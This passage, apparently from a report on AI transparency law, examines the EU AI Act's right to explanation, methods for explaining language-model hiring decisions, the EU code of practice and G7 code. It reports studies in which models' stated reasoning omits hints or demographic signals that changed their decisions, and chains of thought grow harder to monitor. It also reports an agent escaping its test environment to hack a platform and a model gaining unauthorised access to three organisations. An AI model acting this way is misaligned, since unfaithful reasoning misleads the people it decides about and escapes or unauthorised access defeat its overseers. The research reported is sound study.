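For high-risk systems, the amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the duties in Articles 11, 13 and 14. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, outside these sections, and the AI Act Service Desk's updated text shows no change to it. On a plain reading, that right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the date Austria's social affairs ministry gave consumers before the amendment (Sozialministerium, 2025).

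Marta would still struggle to use Article 86 in December 2026. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so the supermarket could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. The exemption for older systems is a bigger problem. It covers deployers of any high-risk system that reaches the market before the postponed duties begin, which includes every stand-alone system now in use. On a literal reading, Article 86 is in force but applies to no systems until December 2027. A court might avoid this by limiting the exemption to the postponed duties, but the text exempts older systems from the whole regulation except its bans on certain practices.

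The postponed sections also contain many of the duties that make the right usable. Until they apply, the software company does not have to give the supermarket the instructions required by Article 13, and the supermarket does not have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. Applicants who don't know about the system are unlikely to ask what part it played.

Article 86 will have less support than the other duties even after 2027. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but not on Article 86. It also sets maximum fines for breaching certain listed duties, and Article 86 is not on the list. During the negotiations, France warned that companies might think they could not be fined for breaching unlisted duties. The final text from the European Parliament and Council lets each country set administrative fines for any infringement, so the penalty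 for ignoring Marta's request may depend on the country.

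## Language models: what can be explained about a single answer

Marta's question would be harder to answer if the supermarket used a language model instead of a scoring tool. Suppose the supermarket gives a model the job advert and 80 applications and asks it to rank them. A recruiter interviews the top ten and rejects Marta, who is ranked 34th. She asks why.

SHAP suits models with a fixed list of inputs, such as income and card use. Marta's application is several hundred words of free text, and a number for each word would tell her little. The supermarket could instead pass on the reasons the model writes, ask a specialist to trace the model's internal computation, or rerun the ranking after changing one fact in her application.

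Whether Marta relies on Article 86 or the GDPR, the explanation must be true of her own rejection, and she must understand it. Someone must also be able to check it, or she will be in the same position as CK, who received an account that did not fit the result. It must also be cheap enough for the supermarket to produce whenever an applicant asks.

### The reasons a model writes

If the supermarket asks the model why Marta came 34th, it will get an answer within seconds, perhaps that she has only eight months of shop experience and that other applicants have led teams. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train models to produce this text, called a chain of thought, because it improves their answers to hard problems. The model generates it like any other text, and nothing ensures that it includes everything that affected the ranking, even though it looks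 like a record of how the model reached the result.

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought omits an influence on the answer by planting one. In a 2025 experiment described in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more reliable.

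Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged them in 69.7 percent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its earlier result, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. The result also depends on the counting method, since a second automated procedure put the overall rate for the same cases at 82.6 percent. No one can say which figure is right, because faithfulness has no directly observable gold standard, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out.

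Marta would probably see only the final answer, which is much less complete than the chain of thought. In a rough keyword search, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem without them. For example, some models gave the same answer to two questions that required opposite answers, and justified it differently each time.

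An experiment on hiring comes closest to Marta's case. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés from IT workers and changed only the signs of race or gender, such as the name. All the models had instructions not to discriminate, and in a simple set-up they hardly did. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the models' stated reasoning. With Claude 4 Sonnet, they examined 63 résumés for which the decision flipped when only the demographic signal changed, and the reasoning never mentioned that signal.

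Newer work has found similar omissions for influences that the researchers did not choose in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had one model suggest facts that might affect decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They then added or removed each fact in up to 2,500 cases and recorded how seven other models decided. A fact counted as an unstated influence if it shifted a model's decisions but the model cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where its decision flipped. Most of the influences they found in hiring shifted decisions by three to five percentage points. They included gender, race and, in one model, the ability to speak Spanish.

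One pair of loan applications in this study differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the first case and as outweighed by good credit in the second. An applicant who received the first explanation could confirm that the ratio was correct and would have no reason to suspect that anything else had counted. However, for most of the other combinations of model and fact, Arcuschin and colleagues dropped the fact from their list because the model had openly cited it.

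The problem persists in models from 2026. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Reframing a report reversed between half and four-fifths of the decisions the researchers had selected, but the models acknowledged the framing in only 20 to 68 percent of cases. They also emphasised some facts that had made little difference. Because of how the decisions were selected, these figures are not general error rates.

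### Tracing the computation

Mechanistic interpretability examines what a model computes rather than what it writes. A language model passes numbers through many layers. Neurons, small units that each turn the numbers they receive into one new number, do much of the computation in each layer. For years, most researchers thought single neurons could not be interpreted because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, so they trained additional models to re-express the neurons' activity as features, patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. A circuit is a group of neurons or features that together carry out a step of the computation.

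In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic used features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, produced particular answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents the results as attribution graphs, diagrams of the features involved in one answer and how they affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had developed the tools on a smaller model with 18 layers.

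One example is the sum 36 + 59. To make a graph, the researchers first train a replacement model in which features stand in for the original's neurons. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. The researchers run the sum through the replacement model and note which features are active. To find out what a feature represents, they look at other texts that activate it. They then calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final answer, delete the connections that matter little, and group similar features by hand. Where the replacement's numbers differ from the original's, they add an "error node" to show how much remains unexplained.

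The graph for 36 + 59 contained two parallel paths. One estimated the total. The other dealt only with the last digits, and led from a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to a feature for answers that end in 5. Combined, the estimate and the last digit gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The likely reason is that the model learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding.

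A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues altered features in the original and observed the effects. In one text, the model had to work out the year 1995 by an addition the text did not spell out. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998, as the graph predicted.

Another of their examples is more like a decision about a person. They described to the model a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and had it choose one more symptom to ask about. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the text did not contain the word. Her pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by her blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested a different question. A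 comparable graph for Marta might show, without relying on the model's own account, that her short work history counted for more than her lack of a food hygiene certificate.

She probably would not get a satisfying graph. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these capture only a small part of what the model did. The method also does not explain the model's attention layers, which move information from one part of a text to another. This is a serious gap for a ranking, because the model has to compare 80 applications with one another. Each graph also explains only one fragment of output, and a ranking contains many.

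### Readable neurons

In 2026 two groups argued that researchers may not need a replacement model to trace circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits directly through neurons and found that they needed no more neurons than features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks that it was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent have one main function.

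In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons active in each layer of one model, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent.

A whole answer may still be hard to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many neurons for each fragment of text as the smallest. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

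If the hypothesis is right, specialists will be able to trace a model's computation faster and with fewer gaps. Marta would still need someone to turn the activity of thousands of readable neurons into a reason. That person would have to decide what to leave out, as a lender does when choosing which reasons to put in an adverse action notice.

### Running the decision again

The supermarket can test whether a particular fact mattered, without understanding the model, by changing that fact and running the ranking again. Language models usually involve some randomness, so it needs to run each version many times. Suppose Marta reaches the top ten in 4 of 50 runs with her original application. When the supermarket changes her eight months of shop experience to three years, she reaches the top ten in 31 of 50, so her short experience clearly counted against her. With a man's name on the otherwise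 unchanged application, she reaches the top ten in 5 of 50. This suggests that her gender made no large difference, although 50 runs are too few to rule out a small one.

The result is a counterfactual explanation, the kind the CJEU said could be sufficient in CK's case. It is easy to understand, and it depends on what the model does rather than what it writes about itself. It does not show how the model used Marta's experience or whether it should have.

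A changed result can also be hard to interpret. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that language models can be highly sensitive to spacing, capital letters and punctuation, so an edit may move Marta up or down for reasons unrelated to its content. A careful tester would also make some meaningless edits and see how much they change the ranking.

What looks like one fact in a résumé may also be several. For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. They asked five older models to estimate salaries. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in every test, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. However, the male and female versions also described the applicant differently, for instance as a "technical lead" or a "people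 manager". The researchers then gave both versions the same descriptions. In the tests where the name, title and pronouns still had a detectable effect, they accounted for only about a third to three-fifths of the gap. If the supermarket changed the name, title, pronouns and description together, it would not know which had mattered.

These gaps are averages, and for a single résumé the difference can go either way. Being a woman might therefore not hurt Marta's application even if the model disadvantages women overall, or might hurt it badly even if the model favours them. An influence of three to five percentage points, like those Arcuschin and colleagues found, leaves most individual decisions unchanged. Detecting it takes hundreds or thousands of cases, which a regulator could require but Marta could not assemble.

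A rerun also can't show the effect of a fact that nobody thinks to change. As with a credit application, changing one fact at a time can miss a reason if either of two facts would have been enough to keep Marta out of the top ten. The tester would have to change both together, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of facts.

Finally, the supermarket must still have access to the same model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between older and newer models. If the provider has replaced its model since Marta applied, a new test could lead to the opposite of the true conclusion about her rejection.

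### How the methods compare

| | True of this decision? | Understandable? | Checkable? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Often, but may omit what mattered | Yes | Not on their own | Almost free |
| Attribution graph | Partly, when the method works | Only with a specialist's help | By specialists with access to the model's internals | Not for routine requests |
| Reruns with one fact changed | Yes, for the fact tested | Yes | By anyone with the same model and applications | Usually |

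Reruns do best in this comparison, but their cost adds up. Testing ten facts and two meaningless edits, with 50 runs each, takes 600 rankings. If each ranking costs ten cents, the supermarket would pay €60 to answer Marta and €4,200 to answer all 70 rejected applicants. Only some of them will ask, and prices are falling.

### Could this soon be enough for the law?

The best evidence for optimism concerns the cheapest method. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to decide cases such as whether an employee was likely to resign, and to explain their answers. Other models then predicted each model's decision in a case that differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then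 with it. The measure is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 75 percent of the time without the explanation and 80 percent with it, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20 percent. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 percent. They were also more useful than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that a model's account of its own decision contains some real information about that decision.

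But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These results seem to conflict with the hiring experiments in one respect. When Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make the explanations more misleading. The explanations were more misleading when education or occupation changed. However, the study's figures would barely show an influence that shifts decisions by a few points, so models may describe the main reasons fairly well and still omit small, unlawful ones.

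A company could combine the methods, using the model's stated reasons to decide which facts to test and reruns to check them. If the model wrote that Marta lacked experience, and reruns showed that more experience would have put her in the top ten, the supermarket could tell her so with good evidence. It would not have to explain the whole model, because Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. The supermarket can describe much of that role without any of these methods, for example by saying that the recruiter interviews only the top ten. Combining the methods is probably the closest that language models will come to a legally adequate explanation in the next few years.

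There are good reasons to doubt that the combination will be enough. It can confirm that experience mattered, but it cannot rule out that Marta's name, age or accent in writing mattered too, which is what an applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know. Stated reasons may also become a worse guide to what should be tested. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models, and that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without one. Google DeepMind also reported more difficulty with Gemini 4 Argon, though its reasoning is still legible. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators that developers should publish, including faithfulness, and found that no leading developer reports them all. The supermarket therefore cannot easily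 choose a model by how reliable its explanations are.

The supermarket could choose a different design. Young describes a method in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program, which an ordinary computer runs to get the answer. The program shows exactly how the answer came about. Similarly, the supermarket could use the model only to extract a few facts from each application, such as years of experience and certificates, and then rank the applicants with a points table. Marta could check the extracted facts and add up her own points. The supermarket would lose the model's judgment of anything that doesn't fit in the table, such as how well she explained why she wanted the job.

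## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Marta's supermarket would probably buy its ranking tool from a software company, which might have built it on a language model from a developer such as OpenAI or Google. The software company can't tell the supermarket much about a model it did not train, so Article 53 of the AI Act also puts duties on every developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Developers can show how they fulfil these duties by signing a code of practice, which is voluntary and sets out one way to do so.

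### The duties behind the code

Article 53 requires a developer to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer must give information about its model to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on it. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

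These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released from that date, but the Commission could enforce them only a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is one of the most advanced, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

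Annexes to the Act list the topics that the documentation must cover but do not specify how precise it has to be. The code fills this gap. Independent experts wrote three drafts before the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of systemic-risk models.

### The model documentation form

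The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, commits signatories to record at least the items in a model documentation form, using either the form itself or their own format. The AI Office can request every item, while downstream providers are entitled to only some of them.

| Part of the form | Items | For downstream providers |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Names of the developer and the model, evidence that a copy is authentic, release dates, other models it builds on | Most items |
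| Model properties | Architecture, design specifications, types and maximum size of inputs and outputs, number of parameters | All but the design specifications |
| Distribution and licence | Channels through which customers get the model, licence terms | Yes |
| Use | Acceptable-use policy, intended uses, suitable kinds of AI system, technical means, hardware and software needed to build the model into a product | Yes |
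| Training process | Main stages and methods of training, key design choices and the reasons for them | No |
| Data | Type and origin, how the developer obtained and selected the data, amount, main characteristics, cleaning and filtering, checks for unsuitable sources and for bias | Type, origin, cleaning and filtering |
| Computing | Training time, amount of computation, method of measurement | No |
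| Energy | Energy used in training, computation needed to run the model, methods of measurement | No |

The developer must have the documentation ready when it releases the model, keep the documentation up to date, and store earlier versions until ten years after the release. The AI Office receives documentation only by requesting the particular items it needs for its work, and it sets the deadline for the reply. National authorities can obtain information through the AI Office when they strictly need it, for example to check a high-risk system built on another company's model.

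Downstream providers can also ask for information that isn't in the form if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act. Signatories normally have 14 days to reply and can still protect their trade secrets.

A completed form documents a model but does not explain any of its outputs. The software company might learn from it how much text the model can read at once. If 80 applications exceed that limit, the company knows it must split them up, and it can tell the supermarket about the limit. But the developer filled in the form before Marta applied, so it cannot show why the model ranked her 34th. The reasons recorded under "training process" cover only the developer's design choices, such as leaving certain websites out of the training data.

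### The public summary of training data

The code gives the public very little information. Signatories must publish contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request documentation, but the code only encourages them to consider publishing more. The public learns more from the training summary, which Article 53 requires from every developer, whether or not it has signed the code.

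Developers must write the summary using a template that the AI Office published on 24 July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gives the template's length as six pages. The first section covers the developer, the model and the broad types of data. The second covers sources, which include public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data (data generated by other AI models). The third covers how developers respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

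The answers can be very rough. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that developers state the amount of text by ticking one of three bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the fragments into which models divide text), so its upper end is 10,000 times its lower end. SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, is in the same top band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The answers about sources can be more informative. OpenAI and Meta, for instance, disclosed that they had trained models on user data.

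For scraped websites, developers have to list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that companies were unsure of this requirement's scope. A novelist could check whether a large online library is on the list, but not whether the developer used her book. If a small website had copied the book, the summary might not list that website.

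Blankvoort and colleagues graded the first summaries. They divided the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives its name and whether it gives a contact address. They scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted the score by importance. They then combined the scores into one grade for transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and another for usefulness (how easily people can find and understand the document).

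In January 2026, researchers found only five summaries to grade. Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 did worst, with a D and an F. Microsoft answered one question about data sources only by saying that it follows the laws on personal information. The researchers found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

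Maynard attributed most of the gaps to the later deadline for older models, but that deadline cannot explain the absence of Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in 2026. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that developers were waiting for one another to go first while nobody could fine them.

Many more summaries have appeared since then. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which continues the study, had found 80 and graded 64 of them. The increase is most likely due to approaching enforcement, since the duty had not changed. The researchers' preliminary list of models without a required summary still included 46 models, 14 of them from Google. No graded summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI earned more than a C+ for transparency.

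The grades measure how well developers completed the template rather than how much people can learn from it. Bria AI, which trains its models only on licensed data, could answer "no" to many questions and still score 100 percent in those sections. The researchers also had no access to the training data, so they could not check whether a well-written summary was true.

### What signing changes

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Commission says following the code will mean less administrative work and more legal certainty than showing compliance in other ways.

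The code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act, so signing does not fully protect a company. Developers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard exists, and following that standard would give them a presumption of compliance.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means, for instance by writing their own documentation on the topics in the Act's annexes. The Commission has described the extra work in more detail for a later code, on AI-generated content. Non-signatories of that code may have to compare their measures with the code's and may receive more requests for information, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Non-signatories of the general-purpose AI code can probably expect much the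 same.

When the Commission confirmed the code, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company can legally refuse to sign, though a developer that fears a large fine has a strong reason not to refuse. The US administration therefore overstated the pressure when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

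About 26 companies initially signed the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

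Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code harmed innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach. Meta's objection is weak against the transparency chapter, since most items in the documentation form come from the Act's own annexes. It is stronger against the safety chapter, which is much more detailed than the articles it is based on.

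So far, signatories have not written noticeably better training summaries than other developers. The table gives the AI Accountability Lab's grades for some of the models.

| Model | Developer | Signed the code? | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | Yes | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | No | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Yes | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Yes | C+ | D+ |
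| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Yes | C | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | Safety chapter only | C | C |
| Muse Spark | Meta | No | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | No | D+ | D+ |

The grades depend more on the kind of developer than on whether it signed the code. Small developers of open models, which have fewer secrets to protect, do best. The comparison does not cover the confidential documentation, which signing may well affect.

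### Too much paperwork, or too little for the public?

Developers mainly object that compliance is burdensome and could expose their trade secrets. Google signed, but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. The form reduces this risk because only the AI Office can see the most sensitive items, and the Act obliges it to keep them confidential. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small teams of researchers can produce a good training summary, well-funded companies can too. This is convincing for the summary, although a large company has more data sources to describe and a greater risk of being sued.

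Other critics think the public gets too little information. Open Future, an organisation that campaigns for open access to knowledge, had proposed its own design for the template. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it welcomes that the AI Office adopted the categories of data sources from that design and covered every stage of training. But Open Future had wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and the AI Office chose broad ranges instead. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* also doubts that the summaries will help copyright holders much in practice.

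The Commission's defence rests on the Act's preamble, which says that the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, with due regard for trade secrets. This justifies some vagueness, but not a scale that puts a small open model in the same band as one of Google's largest. Even a few more bands would help and would reveal little to competitors.

Other problems would remain even with exact figures. Nobody audits the answers, Maynard notes, and there is no central register of summaries, so readers have to search developers' websites. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that lists of data leave out the practices, standards and reasons that shaped a dataset. Some of those reasons belong under key design choices in the documentation form, but that form is confidential.

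Martino Lena (2026) makes a similar argument about safety in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. A developer decides what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and someone else could have decided differently. Developers report their results but do not have to disclose that these decisions were choices. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without telling developers which ones to make.

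### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a developer to correct a problem and, in serious cases, have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The 3 percent limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

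The AI Office says it prefers to start with informal discussions, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It has few staff for anything more demanding. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported the size of its evaluation unit just before the powers took effect. The AI Office has since gained a lead scientific adviser and can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and downstream providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

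The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, infers from the requests that the Office now expects developers to have their documentation ready, and either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, non-signatories will find it hard to depart far from the code.

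Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had published no training summary or had not replied to its informal questions. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

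Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Legal experts disagree over whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

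*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more information: how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought. The question about monitoring is closer to interpretability than anything in the documentation form, but it concerns the developer's ability to supervise a model, and the answer would not give Marta a reason for her rejection.

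By early December 2026 the AI Office had announced no fines under these rules. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also asked the EU to develop ways to verify developers' claims about computing power, test results and the like, because it otherwise depends on what developers declare. The documentation form has the same weakness, since a company could fill in every item and still get some wrong.

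Developers may still be fined after a slow investigation. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart this period, up to a total of ten years.

### A second code, for AI-generated content

The EU also combines a binding article with an optional code for AI-generated content. Article 50 of the Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, sets separate duties for developers and users of AI systems. Providers of chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect its origin, for example with an invisible watermark or data attached to the file.

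Deployers must disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video. They must also disclose when AI generated or altered a text published to inform people about matters of public interest. Anyone who uses a system to recognise emotions or to sort people by biometric data must tell the people it is used on. These notices are the simplest form of transparency, because a viewer can benefit from knowing that AI made or altered a video without knowing how the model works.

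The Commission published the code of practice on AI-generated content in June 2026. Its first section covers marking and detection by providers, and its second covers labelling by deployers. The code does not cover notices from chatbots or emotion recognition. An organisation can sign one section or both, but must accept every commitment in any section it signs. Developers of models and companies that sell watermarking tools can also sign the first section, even though the marking duty does not bind them directly.

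About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, around half of them small or young companies, according to the CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). This code has many more signatories than the first partly because deployers such as Lufthansa and Getty Images could join. Meta signed the section for providers, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its refusal to sign the first code was not an objection to EU codes in general. Labelling content is probably less of a burden for a developer than disclosing how it trained a model.

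The AI Office enforces Article 50 for systems that run on the provider's own general-purpose model and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce it for most others. Providers of generative systems released before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start adding machine-readable marks, while newer systems needed them from the start. Content already available before August does not need a mark or a label.

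## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and its public reports

Unlike the EU's code of practice, the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI is not backed by law. Its main practical result is a public register of reports in which organisations describe how they manage AI risks. In November 2026 the register held 60 reports.

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. They issued the code on 30 October 2023. The code offers "voluntary guidance" for developers "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

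### Eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions, only some of which involve sharing information with others.

| | Action | What developers should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify and reduce risks before and after release | Nothing specific, but they should keep technical documentation |
| 2 | Find and fix weaknesses and misuse after release | Nothing specific, but they should keep records of incidents |
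| 3 | Report on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Public reports on all significant new releases |
| 4 | Share information about risks and incidents | Test results and security risks, to other developers, governments and the public as appropriate |
| 5 | Adopt policies for managing risk | The policies, including privacy policies where appropriate |
| 6 | Invest in security | Nothing |
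| 7 | Make AI-generated content identifiable | Which service or model created the content, where feasible |
| 8 | Prioritise research on safety | Research and good practice, which they are encouraged to share |
| 9 | Work on problems such as climate change and health | Nothing |
| 10 | Help to develop technical standards | Nothing |
| 11 | Protect personal data and intellectual property | Nothing specific, though transparency is one suggested measure |

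Under Action 3, the code's main provision on transparency, developers should publish "meaningful information" about each significant release, including its limitations, its effects on matters such as discrimination and privacy, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The reports should be clear enough for deployers and users to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. Article 13 of the AI Act has almost the same wording for high-risk systems, but the code adds the qualifier "as appropriate and relevant".

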